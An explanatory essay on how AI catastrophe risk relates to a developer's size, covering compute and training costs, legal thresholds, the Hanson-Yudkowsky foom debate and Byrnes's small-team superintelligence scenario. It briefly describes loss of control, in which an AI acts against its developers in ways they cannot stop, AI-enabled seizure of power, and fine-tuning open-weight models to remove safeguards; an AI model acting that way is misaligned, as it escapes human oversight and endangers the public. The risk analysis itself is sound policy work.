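# How the risk of AI development depends on the developer's size and resources

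## What does it mean to say that small AI groups pose little risk?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) range from a single person renting eight chips for two days to companies that spend billions of dollars a year on research. Since about 2023, governments have debated rules to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. A common position is that these rules should bind only the largest developers. Its supporters argue that only the most capable current general-purpose models, called frontier models, could cause a catastrophe, and that only large firms and states can build them. Critics reply that a small group could find a cheaper method, that capabilities spread within months, or that the largest developers are the dangerous ones because they are large.

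People mean different things by "catastrophe". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Much of the writing on AI risk concerns far worse events, up to human extinction. The definition affects whether small groups pose little risk, because a model that helps someone kill 51 people need not be as capable as one that could outwit a government.

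### Training, inference and open weights

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input into an output. In training, the developer runs a great deal of text through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both use compute, which engineers count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step on two numbers, and a training run needs so many that people quote the total in powers of ten.

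Training compute is commonly estimated at six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. Vergnes (2026), in *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, trained 3.8 billion parameters on 65 billion tokens, working alone in the evenings. That took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Marin, an open research project, began a larger run in September 2026. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Marin plans to train a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time, on 18 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters count in the estimate, so the run needs roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1,600 times what Vergnes used. The threshold in California's law is 10²⁶ FLOP, about forty times what Marin's run needs.

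Inference on a single answer takes a tiny fraction of this. OVHcloud, a French cloud company, trained its model Olala mini on three European supercomputers, and the finished model runs on an ordinary desktop processor at 50 tokens a second, according to ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model*. Developers can also use more inference to get better answers, by letting a model work longer on each problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that this use of inference has become more important, as has reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The compute used in the first, text-predicting stage is therefore a poorer guide to a model's abilities than it once was.

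A group that could never afford to train a model may well be able to afford to run it, if it can get the weights. Some companies keep their weights closed and sell access over the internet, while others publish them. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* explains that anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on suitable hardware and fine-tune it, which means altering the weights with additional data. The developer cannot recall the copies.

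### The argument and its premises

An early statement of the position came from one of the largest developers. In 2023 OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for international oversight of the most powerful systems, but asked that companies and open-source projects remain free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. The full argument needs three premises:

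1. A catastrophe requires a model above some level of capability.
2. Reaching that level takes resources that small groups lack.
3. A developer adds to the risk only by building such a model itself.

If all three premises are true, the risk lies with large developers and governments can leave small groups alone. OpenAI based its threshold on capability and did not mention size, so the threshold exempts small groups only if the second premise is true.

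The first premise depends on whether a model behind the frontier can still cause a catastrophe. The level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous is roughly fixed, changing only as society's defences get better or worse. The frontier, however, moves with the best system, and Brundage and colleagues include only systems that perform no more than a year behind it. Once the frontier has passed the dangerous level, a model two years behind may have passed it too, and it would still be dangerous even though better models exist. *Small models, big threats* (2026) makes this argument about models under 30 billion parameters, which are gaining abilities that once required large systems as methods improve.

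The second premise depends on what it takes to build a frontier model and who can afford it, whether a small group could reach the frontier first with a better method, and how fast capabilities reach developers with fewer resources. Even people who accept the premise tend to say it may not hold in the future. The California legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but wrote in the same law that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes duties only for very large developers, but concedes that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. There are signs that it is already falling. The startup Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the FLOP, for around half a million dollars (*>10x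 More Efficient Pretraining*, 2026).

The third premise is usually left unstated, and it looks the weakest. A small group that invents a better training method and publishes it may never build a dangerous model, but a richer developer can adopt the method the next week. A small group can also fine-tune someone else's open-weight model to remove its safeguards. The questions about better methods and the spread of capabilities therefore bear on this premise too. Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion only identifies where the risk lies. It leaves open whether large developers take more care than small ones, whether the main danger comes from their size itself, and whether the world would be safer with fewer, larger developers.

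### What "small" can refer to

Size may mean compute, money, staff, data, customers or political power. A developer can be large in one of these and small in another, which is why Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, warn lawmakers against sorting AI developers by ordinary business measures such as headcount. They cite DeepSeek, which is small by such measures but whose models had worldwide influence, and add that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could also pass for small firms by headcount alone. Marin shows that a developer can have a lot of compute without a lot of money, since the chips for its big run were a gift from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. Data is the hardest of the six to check from outside, because only the developer sees the training set.

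Individuals, such as Vergnes, and academic labs are at the bottom of the range. *Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research group trained a two-billion-parameter model from scratch on consumer graphics cards for under $6,900 in compute, and that it comes close to the performance of a small model Alibaba released in 2024. Most university departments could do work like this, which is very far from the frontier.

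A funded startup is harder to classify as small or large. Mirendil, founded in early 2026 by former Anthropic researchers, wants to build models that improve themselves with little human help. Inc. Russia put its staff at a little over 20 in September. Two months later the company announced a $1 billion funding round with Google among the investors, on top of $200 million in June, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*. Mirendil therefore has a small staff but a lot of money: at the price Vergnes paid, about $2.90 per chip per hour, $1.2 billion would rent some 47,000 chips for a year. A small staff may also be less of a limit than it used to be. In one Mirendil project, a single researcher chose the ideas and judged the results while AI agents ran the experiments, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate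 AI research* (2026).

Anthropic is an example of a frontier company. Its framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Such a company has compute, money and customers. Its number of customers is also a measure of its size, because a fault in a model that thousands of businesses rely on reaches all of them at once.

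A government can also be a developer, as Brundage and colleagues note, though developers are usually for-profit companies. So far, European governments have mainly funded AI development. They paid for the supercomputers that trained Olala mini, and the EU is investing in what it calls AI gigafactories. A state also has political power beyond any company's, which it can use to control access to models it didn't train. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that on June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

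### Three routes to catastrophe

The effect of a developer's size also depends on how the catastrophe comes about. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop, so it can happen without anyone intending harm. The chance of this depends on how capable the system is and on how carefully the developer trains, tests and confines it. Capability makes large developers the greater risk, because they have the strongest systems first and often run them in-house before any release. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can do harm without reaching the public. Large developers could be more or less careful than small ones. A large firm can pay for a safety team that a group of ten cannot, but it may also pressure that team to approve a system in time for a launch.

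Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, for instance to design a pathogen or break into a power grid's computers. This risk depends more on who can get the model than on the size of its developer. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for dangerous requests and cut off the customer. A twenty-person startup that publishes its model's weights gives up that control. Mint reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of cyber and biological attacks using open models. Anthropic sells closed models, so he has a commercial interest in the warning, but the mechanism is real. Misuse may not even require a general-purpose model. A system trained on specialised data could be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests, and a small group might be able to afford to build one.

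The remaining route is a seizure of power, in which a person, company or government uses AI to take control of a state or to gain power that nobody else can check. Size helps directly here, because the plotters would want chips to run many copies of a model, customers or agencies that depend on it, and a position in or near government. A small group with one clever model has none of these. Someone who thinks this is the most likely route has good reason to leave small groups alone, but not to feel comfortable about large ones.

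Official lists of AI risks tend to leave this route out. Anthropic's framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. California's definition covers weapons of mass destruction, crimes and cyberattacks that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from human control, and it expressly excludes lawful activity of the federal government. OpenAI has come closer to the subject. Its proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), says that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI. Another OpenAI policy paper, which Koetsier summarises in *Surviving SuperIntelligence*, calls for mechanisms against a dangerous concentration of power.

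### One project, all projects, one more project

"Small groups pose little risk" can mean that a single project poses little risk, that all such projects together pose little risk, or that one more project would add little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand small groups each have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that one large developer has a one-in-a-hundred chance. Each small group is then a hundred times less likely to cause a catastrophe than the large developer. But if the chances are independent, the thousand groups together have a nearly one-in-ten chance, more than nine times that of the large developer. Real projects share methods and downloaded models, so their chances are not independent and their combined risk is harder to calculate.

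If the second premise holds strictly, no small group can reach the dangerous level, and a thousand such groups are as harmless as one. But if each group has even a tiny chance of reaching it, the number of groups matters, because more groups make it more likely that one will succeed.

How much risk one more project adds depends on what already exists. A startup that publishes a model no better than one already free to download adds little to the risk of misuse, however dangerous the model is. The same release a year earlier might have added a lot. SB 53 contains a version of this test, since it disregards the risk from information that people could find in much the same form from another source. In the text that AGORA reproduces, however, that source must be something other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot rely on the fact that a rival's model already gives the same answer.

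A new group can also affect risk by changing what other developers do. It may push rivals to release sooner, or it may publish a safety technique that they all adopt, reducing risk overall. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a field in which "the risks to society depend on the actions of many developers". A government deciding whether to exempt all small groups needs to estimate their combined risk, including these effects on others, while a university or an investor deciding whether to back one more group needs to know how much risk that group would add.

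## What does it take to build a frontier model, and who can afford it?

Training one of the largest models takes hundreds of times more computation than a group with a few hundred chips can do in a reasonable time. If frontier models were the only ones that could cause a catastrophe, the case for leaving small groups alone would rest mostly on this gap.

The largest training run on public record produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the threshold in California's law and 200 times what Marin's run needs. Later models may well have used more, but their developers have not published figures. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for what is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, but this is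 one writer's estimate.

The compute needed to reach the frontier also keeps rising. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought only about 1.5 times as much performance each year since 2023. A group with a fixed budget therefore falls behind the largest training runs by a factor of more than three each year.

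### From chips to years

Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak. Suppose a small group has sixteen of them. Together they perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so a training run of 10²² FLOP takes

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 625,000 seconds,

or slightly more than a week. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is 10,000 times as much work. Ten thousand weeks is about 190 years, and the few extra hours in each bring the total to 198.

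Those are minimum times, because they assume that every chip runs at full speed without a break. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for the main stage of training and less for reinforcement learning. At those rates the group's one-week run takes three to seven weeks. Their range applies to the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, so a well-run H100 cluster might do somewhat better. For 10²⁶ FLOP the times are:

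| H100 chips | At full speed | At 35% utilisation | At 15% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 198 years | 566 years | 1,320 years |
| 300 | 10.6 years | 30 years | 70 years |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 33 days | 77 days |

Training for longer does little to make up for having few chips. Epoch AI calculates that a training run longer than about nine months is a poor use of money, because chips and methods improve so quickly that the developer would do better to start later. In nine months, 300 chips at realistic utilisation perform between 1 and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, between a five-hundredth and a two-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

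Denain and Wu turn FLOP into dollars with a short formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The cost of a training run can be estimated by multiplying the number of chip-hours by a rental price, assumed here to be $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Assuming mid-range values of 25% utilisation and $2.25 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 112 million chip-hours and costs about $250 million. Across the full ranges of utilisation and price, the cost varies from $120 million to $560 million. A run the size of Grok 4's would cost five times as much. Developers who own their chips can spread the purchase over several years of use and pay less per run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates on that basis up to July 2026. The most expensive run in those estimates cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as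 GPT-4 in 2023.

People in the industry expected training costs to rise even faster. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites Dario Amodei's prediction that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year, and warns that some research might soon be open only to the best-funded organisations. The prediction looks too high for the runs whose cost outsiders can estimate, but the warning has held up. If chips keep improving at their recent rate and nothing else changes, the cost of a $250 million run will fall to $5 million in about ten years.

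### The rest of the bill

Developers spend more on finding out what works than on the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that less than 10% of it went to the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million.

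A company that follows the leaders should be able to skip some of the experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea and Z.ai's doesn't, but three companies are too few to show much either way. MiniMax spent the least of the three, but still far more in a year than most small groups will ever raise.

Staff are a smaller obstacle than compute. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) reproduces Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, in which compute makes up 57 to 70% of each company's total. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute, and its compute spending rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its workforce is modest for a company of that size. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports revenue of roughly $14 million per employee in May 2026, which implies a little over 2,000 employees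 given Anthropic's annualized revenue of $30 billion by the end of March.

Much of this money goes into data centres. The largest by power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), is one that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. It has about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), draws a little less electricity than the New Carlisle site but has more computing power, equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and equip. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should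 pass two gigawatts in 2028.

### Who has the chips

Five companies train most of the leading American models. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives median estimates of the computing power each was using at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents: 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The order at the top is uncertain, since DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. A group with 300 chips has about one two-thousandth of what the smallest user of the five had.

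Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from these firms and a few others.

Computing power is divided just as unevenly between countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries combined, so most governments could not match a frontier developer either. China's position is hard to measure because smugglers brought in somewhere between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its domestic sites are far behind. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has 7% of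 the computing power of Colossus 2.

Although ownership of the chips is concentrated, other developers can still get access to them. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to a tentative estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and much of the rest is available to rent. Anthropic agreed to take over all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A newcomer with enough money doesn't need its own data centre if a cloud company will accept it as a customer.

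The number of models above any fixed compute threshold will also grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious case and 80 in its aggressive case) and more than 200 by 2030. One developer can account for several models, but the 2030 total would probably include models from companies that few people now consider frontier developers.

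### How much compute explains

The shortage of chips matters only as far as compute determines what a model can do. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured this on 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and an estimate of training compute from the usual parameters-and-tokens rule. They then fitted this equation:

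ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The period effect measures improvements in method that the whole field shares. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", is whatever lets one company get more from the same compute, such as better data or engineering. The remainder is what sets a model apart from others by the same company. The fitted β was 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2.

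Any of the other effects can be converted into a multiple of compute by dividing it by β and raising 10 to the result. For example, Microsoft's developer effect was 1.41 and β was 0.79. Ten to the power of 1.41 ÷ 0.79 is about 60, so Microsoft's models needed about a sixtieth of the compute to do as well as the comparison group's.

At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance differences. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last, while shared improvements in method were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. This makes the frontier hard for a small group to reach. Even if it were 60 times as efficient as its rivals, a group running 300 chips for nine months would have the equivalent of only an eighth to a third of the compute used to train Grok 4.

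The frontier result relies partly on uncertain compute estimates. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, and the study uses about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch's figure for the largest known run. For large closed models, it used estimates from a single website, LifeArchitect.ai. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models concerned, compute was still the main driver. They also left out reasoning models, which use much of their computation at inference. When they added ten of these, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. Reasoning models have led the field since, so the estimate of 80 to 90% may be too high for 2026.

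Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in performance. Company-specific effects explained 14 to 18%, and differences between individual models explained the largest share. So below the frontier, a group with little compute can outperform one with more.

Among smaller models, some developers are up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others, but this gap favors large companies. Nvidia and Microsoft are at the top of the range, and the comparison group consists of small developers, who on average were short of good methods as well as chips. All ten major companies were estimated to be more efficient than that group, although the estimates for several of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are too noisy to distinguish from no advantage.

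Some of the large firms' advantage may come from how compute is counted. The compute rule counts only the training of the model itself, so when a company uses a large model to teach a small one, the large model's compute is left out. Many of the developers in the data, including small ones, had fine-tuned someone else's model, since 770 of the entries were built on only 211 base models.

Mertens and colleagues found nearly as wide a spread in efficiency inside single companies. A model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th percentile from the same developer. Some of that difference comes from specialisation and some probably from luck, and a large developer has more chances to get lucky because it can afford more attempts. On a mathematics benchmark, the spread rose to 186-fold. A group seeking one narrow ability may therefore gain more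 from clever choices than a group building a general-purpose model, which matters if the narrow ability is dangerous.

### From "cannot train one" to "poses little risk"

These figures support a limited conclusion: with known methods, a small group cannot train a model on the scale of the largest ones. They say much less about how capable a model it could train. Epoch AI scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and lists their estimated compute:

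| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Epoch marks the first two compute figures as speculative, but Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within two points of Grok 4 on roughly a hundredth of the compute. That is a small gap given that the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year. Moonshot is not a small group, and the table excludes the cost of its experiments. But in nine months, 300 rented chips could perform between 25% and 60% of the FLOP in Kimi's final training run, for $3 million to $6 million. A small group could therefore come close to completing that run, although the same arithmetic rules out training Grok 4.

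A group can also skip training by using a model with published weights, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, so the cost of training doesn't prevent it from misusing AI. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

A small group's budget can also grow very large. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, about as much as it now spends in four days.

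## Could a small group get there first with a better method?

The cost of a frontier model depends on the methods used to build it, so a small group that found a much cheaper method might reach or pass the frontier with chips it can already afford. In the boldest version of this idea, which is older than large language models, a small team builds superintelligence, an AI that reasons far better and faster than people in nearly every field.

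### The debate over "foom"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this question on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated it in person in June 2011, and Hanson returned to it in 2014, according to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected a jump he called "foom", in which an AI improves its own design, the improved AI is better at improving designs, and the process runs away within weeks or hours. In a summary of his position quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he calls the increase local, meaning that one system pulls far ahead of everything else. A local jump could start anywhere, including in a small laboratory.

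Hanson agreed that machines would probably overtake people at almost all mental tasks eventually. But in a 2014 post quoted in the wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he found it hard to accept that one project with "only a tiny fraction of world resources" could do it in weeks. To do so, the project would have to make discoveries faster than everyone else combined, even though it would have learned most of what it knows from them.

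The audience was closely divided when Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in 2011 whether the first to enter an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and trailed by 32 to 33 after it. Hanson remarked in *Debating Yudkowsky*, on Overcoming Bias, that contrarians usually win such debates. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky mentioned MIRI's basement as a possible place to do the work, though not a necessary one.

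Since then, the leading AI systems have come from an industry that spends billions of dollars a year, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

### Byrnes's premises

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, gives the fullest recent defence of the small-team scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He admits that most safety researchers now find the scenario absurd. Unlike the original scenario, his doesn't depend on self-improvement. He thinks the jump would happen even without it, through a new kind of learning algorithm that is far more powerful than today's language models and needs far less compute.

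Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. The plan for a brain has to fit into a small genome, and evolution has had little time to change it since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Yet people used brains of this one design to invent farming, science and computers. Byrnes credits the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which he describes as about 100 million repeating units that all run more or less the same learning algorithm. Nobody knows how the algorithm works. He thinks someone will eventually find out, and that language models are the wrong sort of algorithm and will never do everything people can.

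If Byrnes is right about the training compute, a small group could afford it. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train an AI of human ability from scratch. He also expects the new method to need a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022, and uses GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the yardstick. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is about 13 times what Vergnes used working alone in the evenings and one five-thousandth of California's threshold. At the price Vergnes paid, that much compute would cost around $13,000. Ten H100s would need about three weeks at full speed, or three months at 25% utilisation.

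Byrnes bases this figure on his own opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the essay. But even if the true requirement were 50 times his estimate, a group with 300 chips could still complete the run in nine months.

He then argues that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also the longest he expects this stage to last. He reads the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* as implying millions of person-years for the same gap. He expects the gap to be smaller for a brain-like system because of how it would learn. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, he thinks, limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself,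 as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Anything that could stop such a system from becoming superintelligent would also have stopped it from becoming useful, so a useful one would already have overcome those obstacles. Its developers could then make it bigger, run it faster and copy it.

Byrnes expects that, if all this is right, tens of thousands of actors would be able to train a superintelligence. Knowing the location of every large data centre would be of little use to a government. There would also be hardly any warning, because the method would look like an obscure research topic until shortly before it worked.

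### Objections and replies

One objection is that if such a method existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years, but he lists some that arguably did: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It was still unproved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize, but he argues that its proof might be simple. These cases show only that a late discovery is possible, and the suitcase is a weak comparison because nobody spent billions of dollars trying to improve it, as companies have with AI.

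Byrnes answers people who say that a new method would be just another kind of machine learning by arguing that kinds of machine learning can differ enormously in what they achieve with the same compute. He answers the objection that language models will reach superintelligence first less fully, saying only that he doesn't believe it and expects the world to find out quite soon.

A related objection is that AI agents built on language models will discover the new method themselves. Byrnes expects such agents to remain research tools, much like search engines. He adds that he might not care if he is wrong, because he is worried about what happens after the discovery. But who makes the discovery matters a great deal for the question of size, because if agents make it, the developer with the best agents and the most chips to run them on has the best chance of being first.

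Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has long argued that AI progress will be gradual, questions the sudden jump. He says developers can use scale, speed and copying to make up for an AI's weaknesses before it reaches human level, so its ability should rise in steps. Byrnes replies that gradual progress requires some obstacle that is slow to remove, and he can't think of one.

Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, argued in a comment under Byrnes's essay that early versions of the new algorithm would be inefficient. They might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and improving them would take a while. He points out that the core of a language model is also simple enough for a 30-page guide, but still took many years of research to develop to its current state. On Byrnes's estimate, a version a thousand times less efficient would need 2 × 10²⁵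 FLOP. That is at least eight times what 300 chips can do in nine months, and a twenty-fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Greenblatt therefore expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a much bigger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He also disputes the AlphaZero comparison, estimating that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times more compute.

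Greenblatt's objection is the strongest one to the small-team scenario, because it holds even if Byrnes is right about the brain. A small group with a cheap method won't get there first if a large developer can use a wasteful form of it a year earlier. Byrnes's best defence is that large developers won't be paying attention. Yet he also says the dangerous research consists of people experimenting with toy models and publishing the results, which any company can read.

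Some of the people looking for a successor to language models also have substantial resources. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a handful of prominent researchers who have left frontier companies to look for one. It quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a sceptic of pure scaling, who says the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers".

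### Language models and the Riemann hypothesis

In the summer of 2026 Byrnes still held that language models lack a certain ability to figure things out over long periods, and always will. He explained their successes by saying that they do best where they can copy plenty of human reasoning and a computer can check the answer, as in programming. He considered it an open question whether they could master a subject far from anything people had thought about.

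On August 10 Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it made progress on a related problem. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he and Claude had found together. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed it the next day.

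Alpöge thought of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards the corresponding real setting. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", in an announcement that thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence that AI is not limited to existing human knowledge. In a March interview, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas (quoted in Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Jonathan Keating of Oxford had found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but he called the full proof several orders of magnitude more shocking.

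Byrnes can still defend part of his position. Computers can check proofs, so mathematics is the sort of subject where he expected language models to do well, and a person chose the direction of the work. His test is whether an AI could found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Understanding AI also acknowledges that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

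After the proof, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a different point, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He said a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of driving data and still no car that can drive itself everywhere. His comparison leaves out the teenager's 17 years of prior experience, but it concerns how efficiently a system learns, which is the advantage Byrnes attributes to the brain. The proof is not evidence against this advantage, since a language model can learn inefficiently and still become extremely capable if its developer has enough chips.

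Even if Byrnes is right that a better algorithm exists, he could be wrong that superintelligence requires it. In that case the first superintelligence would be an expensive language model built by a large developer. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Nobody knows yet whether the proof is simple, as Byrnes thought it might be. Alpöge expects others to shorten it massively. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, has written a separate draft proof of about 900 pages, which he says still has problems. One person can make a lot of progress on a very hard problem, but the only complete proof so far has come from a company with more than a million chips.

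### What it has taken to invent better methods

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The innovations all went into two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett, who works at MIRI, wanted to know whether a cap on researchers' compute would slow progress. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and noted the hardware. He found that about half of the 36 would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

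The table gives five of his examples. The last two columns convert his figures into H100s and into time on the sixteen-chip cluster from the earlier example.

| Innovation | What it does | Compute in experiments (FLOP) | Hardware in H100s | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits words into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 | 9 minutes |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 | 42 minutes |
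| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 | 2.4 hours |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a model's training over many chips | negligible | 50 | too few chips |
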